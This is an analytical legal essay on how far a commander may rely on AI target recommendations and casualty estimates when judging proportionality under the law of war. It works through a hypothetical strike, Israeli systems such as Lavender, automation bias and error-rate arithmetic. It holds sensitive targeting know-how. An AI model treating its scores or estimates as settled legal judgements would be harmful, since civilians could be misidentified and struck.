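# When a Commander May Reasonably Rely on AI in a Proportionality Assessment

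## What the law asks of a commander, and where software enters the decision

The proportionality rule in the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The people who plan and order attacks make this judgment, and courts test it against what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. Armed forces now get a growing part of that information from AI decision support systems, which are software that analyses data and offers information or recommendations to the person deciding. The governing treaty dates from 1977 and has no provision on when a commander may rely on such software.

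In a hypothetical case, an army is fighting an armed group in a city. One evening a decision support system that has combined phone records, drone footage and informants' reports produces a target recommendation, which is a proposal that a person or object is a military target. It lists a man as the head of the group's rocket crews in the district, with a score of 87 out of 100. He sleeps on the third floor of a five-storey apartment block. A second system uses the proposed bomb, the structure of the block and the usual number of residents at night to produce a casualty estimate, which is a forecast of how many civilians the attack will kill or injure. It forecasts four civilian deaths. The colonel who must approve or refuse the strike has until dawn, when the man usually moves on. She has not seen the phone records and knows nobody who has been inside the building. Nearly everything she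 believes about the man and his neighbours comes from the two systems.

### The proportionality rule

*Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets out the proportionality rule. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the loss of civilian life, injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects that may be expected from it would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to refrain from launching one that fails this test, and to cancel or suspend one already under way if the failure becomes apparent. The rule is also part of customary law in both wars between states and civil wars, so it binds states that never joined the Protocol, including the United States and Israel.

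"Expected" and "anticipated" both refer to predictions made before the strike. If the colonel reasonably expects four deaths and forty people die, the outcome alone does not make the strike unlawful. But she breaks the rule if she launches a strike expecting forty deaths for a trivial gain, even if the bomb fails to explode. Compliance therefore depends on the quality of the forecast, and the software's role is to supply forecasts.

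"Excessive" has no formula behind it. About twenty experts from sixteen countries met in Quebec in 2016 to clarify the rule, and the record of their meeting by Gisel, in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, collects what guidance exists. Most of it comes from easy cases in military manuals. An air strike on an ammunition dump is lawful although a farmer is ploughing the next field; bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city is not. An example from the Israeli High Court of Justice in 2006 comes nearer to the colonel's problem. Soldiers may shoot at a sniper who is firing from his porch even if they may hit a civilian, the court reasoned, but they may not bomb the building from the air and harm scores of residents and passers-by. Four deaths for one rocket commander falls somewhere between these, and reasonable officers might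 disagree about it. (The criminal version of the rule, in the statute of the International Criminal Court, is narrower: it requires harm that is "clearly" excessive, so an attack can break the rule without being a war crime.)

### Precautions, and why verification comes first

Before any weighing, Article 57 requires precautions in attack. A speaker at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) in Sanremo counted seven components in the article, beginning with constant care to spare civilians, verification of the target, and the choice of means of attack. The attacker must also give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, and must choose the less dangerous of two targets that offer a similar advantage. In practice, the colonel has to ask questions such as whether a smaller bomb would do and whether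 the aircraft could wait until the man is alone on the road at dawn.

An attacker must do "everything feasible" to verify the target, and must take all "feasible" precautions in choosing means and methods. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. On its law and policy blog, the ICRC (2021) described feasibility as the art of the practically possible, and the wording of Article 57 as a compromise between those considerations. If a drone is already circling above the block, watching the entrance for another twenty minutes is feasible, but sending a patrol through streets that the armed group holds to knock on the door almost certainly is not. Most checks fall between the two, and their feasibility depends on the effort and risk they involve and on what the attacker would lose by waiting.

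Verification has to come before weighing because the proportionality rule governs only harm that is incidental to an attack on a military objective. If the man is a baker who bought a second-hand phone that once belonged to the rocket commander, there is no military objective. A different and absolute rule then forbids making him the object of attack, and the colonel has no military advantage to weigh against the harm. Military lawyers have confused the two steps. Two of the manuals that Gisel surveyed give the bombing of a refugee camp, where the refugees are knitting socks for soldiers, as an example of a disproportionate attack. Gisel points out that some of the manuals' examples would break the rule of distinction, which requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians, before proportionality came into play.

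The other precautions come first for a more practical reason. The choice of weapon and hour determines how many expected deaths the commander must weigh. The foreword to Gisel's report treats the two requirements as cumulative, so incidental harm is lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and the harm still expected was not excessive. If the rocket commander could have avoided all four expected deaths by waiting two hours, without losing any military advantage, the strike is unlawful even if four deaths would not have been excessive.

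The Protocol also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt (Article 50(1)). Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article attaches a figure to "doubt". That was tolerable when doubt meant an intelligence officer's uncertainty, but it is awkward when a screen displays 87 out of 100, because it is unclear whether the missing thirteen points count as doubt in the legal sense. The score may not even be a probability, since some systems rank candidates without measuring how often a candidate at a given rank turns out to be a fighter.

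### The reasonable commander

The phrase "reasonable military commander" does not appear in the Protocol. Henderson and Reece (2021), in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, explain that the duty lies with those who plan, decide upon or execute an attack. The reasonable commander is the standard for judging their decisions. This distinction matters here because the analysts who run the two systems are arguably planners too, with duties of their own.

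The standard came into wider use after a committee proposed it in 2000. The committee was reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. It conceded that commanders with different training and combat experience might disagree in close cases, but thought that many would agree on the clear ones. In 2003 the tribunal's judges gave the standard its usual form in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

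The standard is objective but qualified. It is objective because the colonel's honest belief in the forecast is no defence to the charge that she broke the rule if no reasonable officer could have believed it. It is qualified because the reasonable officer is imagined in her position, with the same deadline and sources. Twelve states, including Australia, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, made declarations to this effect when they ratified the Protocol. Commanders decide on their assessment of the information they have from all sources at the time, and are not judged with hindsight.

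"From all sources" means that the commander must seek information as well as use it. A well-informed person is one who has taken steps to become informed, and the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target supports the same reading. If a file that the colonel could open in a minute contains a report that the rocket commander sold his phone last month, a court applying the Galić test should judge her as if she had read the report. On one view that Gisel records, the standard also rises with rank, because senior officers have more information within reach.

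How much latitude remains is disputed. The ICRC's 1987 commentary allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement", but adds that the interests of civilians should prevail where there is reason to hesitate. Some writers treat the commander's estimates of advantage and harm as subjective, and only the final judgement of whether the harm is excessive as objective. If they are right, the software enters at the point where the law defers most to the commander. The US Navy and Canadian forces manuals are stricter and require an estimate of the facts that is reasonable as well as honest. The stricter reading seems better, because a test that let a commander base an objective comparison on any sincere guess would not be objective in any useful sense.

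### Where the software enters

Western armed forces make these decisions through a joint targeting cycle, a procedure for choosing targets and matching a response to each. Dorsey (2025) sets out the cycle's six phases in *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI. In the colonel's case, they run as follows.

1. End-state and commander's objectives. The command decides what it wants to achieve, in this case an end to rocket fire from the district.
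2. Target development and prioritisation. Staff identify, verify and rank targets. The first system works here: it pulls the phone records, footage and reports together, finds that the man's movements and contacts resemble those of known rocket crews, and puts him on the list.
3. Capabilities analysis. Staff compare the available weapons and their likely effects. This is the place for collateral damage estimation, the formal procedure that produces a casualty estimate from weapon effects, buildings and expected occupancy. The second system does part of this work.
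4. Force assignment. The colonel weighs what the first three phases have produced and, if she approves the strike, an aircraft gets the task.
5. Mission execution. The crew flies the mission, and the duty to cancel or suspend stays alive until the bomb drops. Software may be following the man or watching the street for new arrivals.
6. Assessment. Staff find out what the strike did and adjust later operations.

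According to Dorsey, decision support systems are spreading most in target development, capabilities analysis and mission execution. The phase in which the colonel decides is not on that list, but by the time she decides, software has already selected the man she is considering and estimated the harm to his neighbours. The phases are also not strictly sequential, so errors can feed back into earlier ones. If staff record the dead man as a rocket commander because the list wrongly identified him as one, the mistake may become part of the data behind the next recommendation.

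The casualty estimate can also determine who must approve a strike. Some states require higher-level approval when expected civilian harm exceeds a set amount, called a casualty cut-off value when it is a number of expected civilian deaths. With a cut-off of five, the colonel may approve a strike with four expected deaths herself, but one with six would need a general's approval. An estimate that is too low can therefore let a strike go ahead without review by a more senior officer.

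Neither system is an autonomous weapon. Government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states have discussed such weapons since 2013, had a working definition by November 2024. It covers a system that can identify or select a target, and engage it, "without intervention by a human user in the execution of these tasks". The colonel's systems only display their output on a screen, and nobody drops a bomb unless she acts.

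The central controversy over autonomous weapons is whether a machine may attack without human intervention. With decision support, a person always intervenes and bears the usual legal duties. Dorsey rejects the inference this has encouraged, that software errors hardly matter because the human will correct them. Dorsey grants that the same tools can help protect civilians, but argues that recent wars, including the one in Gaza, show software moving into the selection and even the nomination of targets. Under the UN definition, a colonel who approves whatever appears on the screen is still a human user who intervened, so the legal distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons cannot settle whether the human actually corrects the errors.

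### What an error in each output does

The two outputs go to different sides of the comparison, and their errors do different damage.

The expected military advantage depends on the target recommendation. If it is right, the strike kills the man who runs the rocket crews. If it is wrong and he is the baker, the strike kills five civilians, including him, and achieves nothing, so no casualty estimate, however low, can justify it. The recommendation can also be partly wrong. The man might belong to the armed group but drive a supply van for it. He may still be a lawful target, but killing him would bring much less military advantage, and four civilian deaths that were arguably proportionate for the head of the rocket crews may be excessive for a driver.

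The commander must verify that this man is a target, with a presumption in favour of civilian status, before weighing the advantage of striking him. A system's wrong-recommendation share, the share of its recommended targets who are in fact civilians, matters during verification because it bears on how much checking a reasonable officer would want before accepting the next name. Suppose that share is 10 per cent. Out of a hundred strikes like this one, ten would hit the wrong man and kill fifty civilians for no advantage. A planner might then value each strike at nine-tenths of a rocket commander, but that discount would average over a hundred other men without settling whether this man is a target.

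A wrong casualty estimate misstates the harm but does not change the military advantage. Suppose three displaced families moved into the block last week, after the occupancy data were collected, and the expected toll is really twelve deaths, not four. The target is still the rocket commander. If twelve deaths would also have been acceptable, the strike still complies with the proportionality rule. If the limit was eight, the colonel has approved an attack she should have refused. Even in the first case, the error may have undermined her precautions, because waiting for dawn seems less urgent with four lives at stake than with twelve.

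The estimate also covers less harm than the law counts. It includes dead and injured civilians, but the Protocol also counts damage to civilian objects, here the homes of everyone else in the block. Most of the experts in Quebec held that those homes count even if the whole building has become a military objective. They were more divided on illness, such as might follow from a broken sewer, which a few would include and a few would not. One argument against including it was that the estimation methods handle it badly, which comes close to defining the harm by what the tool can measure. Henderson and Reece accept indirect effects that are an expected consequence of the attack, but leave out inconvenience, stress and fear. On any of these views, the colonel has to consider harm beyond the estimated casualties.

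The two errors can also combine. If the first system has placed the man in the wrong block, the second may give an accurate estimate for a building he has never entered.

A software error does not by itself put the colonel in breach of the law, just as an informant's lie would not. Whether she is in breach depends on whether a reasonable commander, with the same access and the same hours before dawn, would have relied on the output as she did. A known hazard here is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The colonel would show it if she dropped a doubt of her own because the score was high, or stopped looking for contrary evidence because the system had displayed none.

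People who accept every rule set out above still hold three different views on what those rules require a commander to know or check before she relies on either output.

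## The case for treating machine output like any other intelligence

The most permissive of the three views treats an AI target recommendation like a report from an informant. The colonel has never met the informant who placed the rocket commander in the apartment block. She cannot observe the reasoning of the analyst who listened to his calls, and she probably could not explain how the drone's camera works at night. Commanders have always based decisions on material like this. People who hold this view argue that the law regulates her decision, and that it makes no legal difference in itself whether a person or a program supplied a particular fact.

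### "Other persons or means"

The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual takes a similar approach. The 2023 version allows people who plan and authorise attacks to rely on information from "other persons or means", not only on what they observe themselves. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary for the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, the lawyer William Boothby thought the drafting left the difference between considering information and relying on it unclear. Boothby argued that a decision-maker must consider all relevant information that is reasonably available, and should then rely on whatever is most reliable and useful, regardless of its source. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof for this, but it rules out attacks based on mere speculation.

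Four years earlier, the United States had applied the same idea to machines in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The paper starts from the premise that the law places duties on combatants and none on machines. In one of its scenarios, a machine only informs the operator, as counter-battery radar does when it works out where an incoming shell came from so that gunners can fire back. A commander may treat such output as "one of the available sources of information".

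In the American paper, how far the colonel may rely on the machine depends on how accurately and consistently it avoids mistaking civilian objects for military ones, whether she gives its assessment the right weight beside other evidence, and how urgent the decision is. Reliance looks reasonable when the machine seldom errs, other intelligence supports its assessment and fighting is under way, and unreasonable when errors are common, the context contradicts the assessment and the decision can wait. If a report on file says the rocket commander sold his phone last month, and dawn is six hours away, the colonel fails this test unless she investigates further before approving the strike.

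Lawyers outside government have reached a similar starting point. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, describe the law as technology-agnostic, since most of its rules apply whatever equipment an army uses. They see little value in the common distinction between software that supports human judgement and software that replaces it. If a commander asks a system whether civilians will be in a building and accepts its answer, it is hard to tell whether the system has supported the commander's judgement or replaced it. In their view, the lawfulness of delegation depends on whether the delegated work and the use people make of the results meet the legal standard, and the amount of thinking delegated does not settle the question.

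### Schmitt's analysis of the Gospel and Lavender

Michael Schmitt, who teaches the law of war at West Point and at the University of Reading, gives the most detailed version of this view in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). The paper examines two Israeli systems. Journalists at +972 Magazine had reported that officers were adopting the systems' output with hardly any checking. Schmitt says he has no first-hand knowledge of how Israeli forces use them. He analyzes them in the abstract, drawing on press reports, the military's explanations, his own experience of targeting and long conversations with specialists.

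Schmitt largely accepts the Israeli military's account of its systems, in which the Gospel suggests buildings that might be military objectives and Lavender is a database about people who may belong to armed groups. Suppose the army intercepts a call about a coming rocket attack. An analyst who needs to know whether the caller is a fighter queries Lavender and gets back all the data already collected on that person. The analyst could assemble the same file by hand, but more slowly and with a greater chance of missing something.

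In Schmitt's account, an analyst compares the Gospel's suggestion with written criteria for military objectives. The analyst can apparently open the raw intelligence behind the suggestion, and can add information the system lacks or reject the suggestion. At least one intelligence officer more senior than the analyst then reviews the conclusion. A planning cell that includes operators, intelligence staff and lawyers decides whether and how to attack, and considers precautions and proportionality at that stage.

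Schmitt then turns to the legal rules. The systems should help an attacker tell military targets from civilians, because overlooked or misrouted intelligence is a significant cause of targeting errors. Schmitt grants that software which sorts information also narrows what the analyst sees, but answers that it removes what appears irrelevant and leaves more time for the rest. It also updates information faster than people can, so analysts are less likely to work from outdated reports. Schmitt adds that all of this depends on the accuracy and reliability of the process that generates the output.

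Both systems help with precautions by giving the person who has to verify a target the information known about it. They help less with proportionality because neither estimates casualties. Detailed knowledge of a target can still reduce harm. For example, a planner who knows which part of a building the enemy uses can choose a weapon and an angle of attack that spare the rest.

Schmitt concludes that neither system is inherently unlawful, and that soldiers can misuse them like any other equipment. Israel would be responsible for such misuse even if the soldiers exceeded their authority.

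This argument depends mostly on the chain of review. The commander Schmitt describes acts on a conclusion that an analyst reached with the machine's help and a senior officer checked, never on raw machine output. The colonel has a score of 87 on a screen. Schmitt's reasoning covers her if an analyst has opened the phone records behind the score and come to the same conclusion, but not otherwise. Schmitt calls reports of analysts accepting whatever the systems generate "especially troubling".

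The analysis also does not cover the commander's second system, which forecast four deaths. Sari and Evans do discuss that case, in which a commander could use a machine only to estimate how many civilians an attack would affect, and then do the weighing herself. She would still have to make sure that the estimate was certain enough for the purpose and consider it alongside whatever else she could reasonably find out.

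### The Israeli defence: a preliminary stage

Several Israeli legal writers defend the same systems on the ground that they are used before the commander decides. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), Tal Mimran, Magda Pacholska, Gal Dahan and Lena Trabucco argued that the Gospel is a support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard, not a weapon or a decision-making system.

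Reports about Lavender appeared two months later, including a claim that officers checked little more than whether the target was a man. Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, found this alarming if accurate, but they placed the step the journalists described at a "very preliminary" point in creating a target. The intelligence officer's decision then goes to a target room, where legal advisers, engineers, operational advisers and more senior intelligence officers revise the proposal and sometimes reject it. On this account, the machine is part of intelligence gathering, and people apply the law at a later stage.

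Mimran returned to the argument in the winter of 2026 with *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*, an article for the legal journal JUSTICE that adds detail on the written procedure of Israel's Intelligence Directorate. Under that procedure, a trained and authorised human analyst must always make the identification, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. Mimran writes that the commander is then supposed to take the sensor data, image times and intercepted messages as a starting point and use professional discretion about anything unusual in the case.

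This defence differs somewhat from the analogy with informants. A commander who trusts an informant acts on what the informant said, whereas the Israeli writers say that people confirm the machine's output before anyone acts on it. If that is how the system works, the commander hardly relies on the machine at all. But the people confirming the output have to check the facts behind it. Suppose a lawyer in the target room receives a file headed "rocket commander" and asks only whether four civilian deaths would be excessive for a rocket commander. If the man is actually a baker, the lawyer has applied the proportionality rule carefully but done nothing to discover the error.

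Mimran and Dahan see part of this difficulty. They acknowledge that commanders will find automation bias hard to avoid in intense fighting, and they want the separate approval and the legal advisers' examination to apply "without exceptions". Their defence therefore holds only if both checks are always applied, and whether Israeli forces always applied them in Gaza is a question of fact.

### Too much information for the analysts

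Officers who defend these systems usually cite the volume of data before they discuss the law. Joseph Votel, the retired general who ran US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that American forces collected a huge amount of data but were "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because they lacked analysts. Votel favours using AI in target selection for that reason. Brad Cooper, the admiral in charge of the same command during the 2026 war with Iran, gave a similar justification in March, when his forces had struck more than 5,500 targets. In a video that DefenseScoop reported, Cooper said that AI tools sift "vast amounts of data in seconds" while humans make the final decisions on what to shoot.

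The colonel's case shows the legal value of this. The report that the rocket commander sold his phone might well be among the intelligence that Votel said goes unread. If the army collected the one document that would have saved the baker but never read it, keeping machines out of the process did not protect him. Large human staffs have also made terrible mistakes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, mentions NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

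The same study includes a figure that American advocates of these tools often repeat. In 2022 a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, a decision support system, did targeting work with 20 people that had occupied 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. This is striking evidence of speed and economy, but it is less helpful to the legal argument because it measures staffing rather than mistakes. Schmitt expects analysts to use the time they save to look more closely at each target. That closer look does not happen if a headquarters instead uses the savings to employ fewer analysts or strike more targets.

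### When ignoring the tool might be the unreasonable choice

If the tools do find what people miss, a commander may have a duty to use them. Schmitt writes that it is "at least arguable" that failing to use such systems would, in certain circumstances, violate the duty to take feasible precautions. The argument follows from the word "feasible". If a commander already has software that can search every report on a man in a minute, the search is feasible.

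The United States made a related argument about weapons in 2019. A missile that reliably recognises the enemy's air-defence radar is more likely to hit it, so choosing that missile could count as a precaution. If an autonomous system could guard an area with more discrimination than a minefield or artillery fire, using it might even be a precaution that an army "should" take.

The fullest treatment for decision support is the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026) by Megan Ezekannagha, a law student and field artillery captain in the Texas Army National Guard. It discusses Maven and two other systems that help American units with counterfire, which is firing on enemy artillery. Ezekannagha starts from the rule in the US manual that combatants must assess in good faith the information available to them. Ezekannagha reads this rule as both protecting combatants from being judged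 in hindsight and requiring them to consider relevant information that is accessible and usable. Software that sorts sensor data faster than any staff could changes what information is "available". Ezekannagha then asks whether decision-makers fail to assess the available information in good faith if they fail to understand or use a system that the army has fielded to reduce uncertainty.

Ezekannagha concludes that commanders whose units have AI systems must learn how the systems work and fit them properly into planning, and that anything less falls short of the good-faith rule. The law mandates no specific technology, so commanders have no general duty to use AI, and they need not accept every recommendation. Ezekannagha also wants operators to be able to edit the fire commands a system generates. If they cannot change or override a command, the system has in effect made the legal determination,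 even though a human signs it off. Ezekannagha sees the largest legal risk when a commander accepts a recommendation as though the proportionality assessment had already been done.

Counterfire is a favourable case for the argument because enemy artillery is a military objective by its nature, so the main uncertainties are where the gun is now and who is near it. The colonel, however, is unsure who a man is, which radar tracking of an outgoing rocket cannot establish.

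The duty to take precautions exists to spare civilians, and nothing in Article 57 obliges a commander to find more people to attack. The argument therefore supports a duty to run a name through the system in search of reasons for doubt, such as the sale of the phone. It does not show that the colonel acts unreasonably if she sees a score of 87 and still refuses the strike. She also cannot be at fault for failing to use software that her army never bought, although her government might face questions about that. The argument also assumes that the tool is better than the method it replaces, which somebody has to establish first.

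### Where an analyst and a system differ

If the colonel doubts the name, she can question the analyst who proposed it in a way that she cannot question a score. She can ask who saw the man, how long ago, and what the analyst would expect to find if the identification were wrong. A good analyst may admit to being less sure than the written report suggests.

Defenders reply that an analyst still stands between the commander and the machine and can look at the raw intelligence. Mimran and Dahan report that, according to the Israeli military, the Gospel presents the information behind each recommendation in a form that a researcher can examine independently. That is a good answer when the reason for a recommendation is a fact in the file, such as drone footage of men carrying rockets into a garage, but a weaker one when the recommendation rests on resemblance. The analyst can read every call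 the man made and still not learn why those calls produced a score of 87. Sari and Evans write that operators who do not know what a system considered, and how much weight it gave each factor, may have to gather and reassess all the intelligence themselves. They wonder what purpose the system would serve if targeting then slowed to human speed.

Perhaps a commander can rely on a system without knowing the reasons for its output. Klaudia Klonowska reviewed the debate in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) and noted that the law does not explicitly require a system to be explainable. Mimran thinks a functional understanding is a good start, meaning that commanders know which data feed the system, how it weights them, and where it is vulnerable. They could gain this understanding through simulations that teach them to recognise anomalies. Experienced analysts often cannot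 explain a hunch either, and Mimran, Pacholska and their co-authors warn against "glorifying human attributes" while demonising machines. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a commander knows to discount an identification that an analyst calls a hunch, and a two-digit number from a system comes with no such warning.

The defenders have the stronger argument on track records, at least in principle. The colonel may have worked with an analyst for two years and know that he is careful with names but careless with dates. She has no such experience with the software, but an army can run a system against thousands of old cases and count its errors, which nobody does with an analyst. She need not do the counting herself, since Sari and Evans accept that commanders may rely on the work of the people who developed, tested and reviewed a system. However, the record has to come from conditions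 like hers. An analyst transferred to a new city usually knows that it is new, but a system may not detect the change. Sari and Evans point out that a system's performance can collapse when its training data do not match the place where an army uses it, or when circumstances change after training.

The more serious difference is that a system can repeat one mistake across a whole list. Suppose thirty analysts each develop twenty names, and one of them wrongly assumes that a phone stays with its first owner. The mistake could affect that analyst's twenty names, and a colleague who knows the local market in second-hand phones may catch it. If the same assumption is built into a system that ranks all six hundred names, it could affect every name that depends on a phone record. Errors can also accumulate across systems. Klonowska cites a warning by Stewart and Hinds that a small flaw in one algorithm's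 recommendation can skew a second process, which then feeds a third.

In what amounts to a reply, the United States argued in 2019 that systems can log everything they do and flag unusual events for review, and that one software update can correct a fault wherever the software runs. Retraining thirty analysts is slower and less certain. But a fault can be corrected only after somebody notices it. If a strike kills a baker and staff record the victim as a rocket commander, the log will show a successful strike and won't reveal the fault.

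The analogy is also hard to reconcile with the intelligence practice of seeking independent confirmation. Schmitt notes that American practice sometimes requires several independent sources before a target qualifies. The output of a system that combines phone records, footage and informants' reports is not independent of those sources. If the colonel has a score of 87 and an intercepted call that was used to calculate it, treating the two as separate sources would count the call twice. An analyst can find the overlap in the underlying data if someone asks for that check.

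In *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI-enabled command systems redistribute thinking across a network of people and machines, as well as speeding up existing staff work. This complicates the analogy with other intelligence, because a decision support system also determines which reports the analyst sees, whereas an informant only adds one.

Critics fear that people will defer to such a system too readily. Schmitt replies from experience that soldiers often trust their own instincts over a machine's output, and that commanders in particular dislike giving up control. Too much scepticism can endanger civilians, if an analyst dismisses a correct warning. There is now experimental evidence of such scepticism. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, a study in which 2,015 Israeli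 military personnel made targeting decisions with a replica of a real decision support system. The study found strong aversion to the algorithm, especially where expected collateral damage was high, and less aversion when the system provided explanations. Blind deference is therefore not inevitable, but a general reluctance to follow the machine is of limited use to the baker, who needs a reviewer able to tell that this particular recommendation is wrong.

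The analogy is also more demanding than it first sounds, because intelligence officers do not treat all informants alike. If one of them brought the colonel a name from an untried informant, she would expect to be told that he was untried, and she would want other evidence before bombing an apartment block. The same caution should apply to a system without a known record. Sari and Evans, who are quite willing to let commanders rely on machines, say that a commander does "no better than flipping a coin" if she strikes on a system's recommendation without sufficient reassurance that it meets the legal standard.

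## The case for relying only on systems whose errors are known

On a stricter view of the law, a commander may rely on a target recommendation only if somebody has measured how often the system is wrong in conditions like hers, and she knows the result. Another officer's good experience with the system is not enough. People who hold this view do not object to software as such, and most expect armies to keep using it. They object that nobody has told the colonel how many people with a score of 87 turn out to be civilians.

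### Checks before the name appears

Most legal writing on verification concentrates on how long the person at the screen had and how far they trusted the machine. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) starts with the choices other people make before the colonel sees a name, which affect how many civilians are on the list. First, someone decides which class of people the army may attack, in this case members of the group's rocket crews. Someone also chooses a method for sorting the city's residents into members and non-members, which might be soldiers at a checkpoint, analysts with files, or software with an analyst to confirm its proposals. Others pick the features by which the software recognises a member and the score at which a resident becomes a proposed target. The software and a reviewer then classify each person. Finally, someone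 has to find the man on the list and establish that he is the person in the building.

Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target covers all of these choices. The legal literature usually gives narrower examples, about whether a known object, such as a bridge, qualifies as a military objective, but a duty confined to that question would protect very few people. Suppose a staff gathers evidence carefully before concluding that a factory is a military objective, but the air force then bombs from so high that the pilots cannot tell the target from the civilian factories nearby. The pilots may hit a civilian factory despite the staff's work. The attackers who bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade made this kind of identification error, mistaking the embassy for a different building.

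With decision support, locating a target becomes a separate problem from identifying him. A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform does both at a glance. A system that picks a man out of phone records leaves finding him to a later step, which may use other sensors and have its own errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that 95 of every 100 men on the list are fighters and that the tracking software places the right man in the right building 90 times in 100. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, 14 or 15 of every 100 strikes will go wrong, so a commander who knew only the first figure would badly underestimate the risk.

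### Civilians spared against military cost

Each of these checks has a military drawback. If reviewers take longer over every name, the same staff get through fewer names, and a stricter standard lets more real fighters escape notice. Most rules of war apply even when following them is burdensome. An army may not bomb a school because sparing it would be expensive. The duty to verify, however, extends only to what is feasible. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible, and therefore compulsory, when the civilian lives it would save outweigh the military burden in time, staff, danger to the army's own troops and missed targets. Wolf distinguishes this test from the proportionality rule because it requires somebody to decide whether the lives or the burdens prevail, without requiring any particular balance between them.

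Suppose engineers could halve a system's errors with a better set of features, but doing so would take more computing time and delay the army's use of the system. The improvement would take 100 civilians off every list of 1,000 if two in every ten recommendations are wrong, but only five if one in every hundred is wrong. It might therefore be required for the first system and optional for the second, even though the extra computing time and delay are the same.

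Nobody can make that comparison without knowing the error rate, so Wolf names measuring it as the first possible precaution when an army chooses a system's features. This seems to me the best argument for this view, because it makes measurement a condition of applying Article 57. An army that has never counted its system's errors has little basis for saying that further checks were not feasible, since it does not know what they would have achieved. Wolf also warns that an extremely high error rate, if reviewers do not correct the errors, may turn use of the system into an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids whatever the military benefit.

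However, the comparison has no common unit. Wolf gives no rule for weighing civilians against days of delay, so two honest staffs with the same figures could reach different answers.

### Features that stand in for membership

Software may detect what makes a person a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for the armed group. More often it has to use proxy features, which are facts that tend to accompany membership without constituting it. A uniform is the classic proxy. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, not because of their clothes, but the proxy hardly ever misleads where every soldier wears a uniform and no civilian does.

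Armed groups that hide among civilians are harder to identify, so software combines many weak proxies. Press reports about Gaza mention membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant, a new phone every few months, and frequent changes of address. None of these makes anybody a lawful target. Civilians in a war often show the last two as well, since families who flee bombing move repeatedly and lose their phones.

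Wolf illustrates the problem with ten weak features. A person who shows all ten has a 90 per cent probability of belonging to the armed group. With nine, the probability might be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which is missing, and with eight it might be 70. A single contrary fact, such as that the person is a woman and the group has no female fighters, could reduce it to 0.1 per cent.

If the colonel's display gives 100 points for a perfect match, it shows 100 for a man who, in Wolf's illustration, has a one-in-ten chance of being a civilian. It is easy to confuse a degree of match with a probability. Wolf treats the reported Lavender scores, which also ran from 1 to 100, as a probability in one passage and as a degree of match in another.

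Somebody must also decide how close a match must be. In another of Wolf's illustrations, an army that lists only people who match every feature will list one civilian for every 99 fighters and miss half of the fighters. If it also accepts people who show 90 per cent of the features, it will find more fighters but list more civilians. Wolf concludes that the commander must quantify both effects to determine whether a stricter threshold is feasible.

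### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

The number of civilians on the list also depends on how rare fighters are in the population, which has nothing to do with the software. In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 are fighters and 970,000 are civilians. A system flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
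| Fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Civilians | 9,700 | 960,300 | 970,000 |
| Total | 36,700 | 963,300 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 36,700 people flagged, 9,700 are civilians, so the wrong-recommendation share is about 26 per cent. The share is this high even though the system correctly passes over 99 civilians in every 100, because civilians are so numerous that 1 per cent of them is a large number compared with 27,000 fighters. To bring the share down to 5 per cent while still finding 27,000 fighters, the system could flag no more than about one civilian in 700.

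The colonel is looking at a name that the system has already flagged, and about 74 per cent of such names are right. A salesman could truthfully quote higher accuracy figures, but they are not much use to her. The system finds 90 per cent of the fighters, and it classifies 987,300 of the million adults correctly, which is almost 99 per cent. Software that never flagged anybody would score 97 per cent on that second measure.

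Legal writers can also confuse two different error rates. Wolf first defines the "rate of false positives" as the rate at which people who are not targets get classified as targets, which would be 1 per cent in this city. Later, in the example about halving the errors, Wolf uses the same phrase for the share of flagged people who are not targets, which would be 26 per cent. An officer who reads "false positive rate: 1 per cent" in a manual needs to know which of the two rates it refers to.

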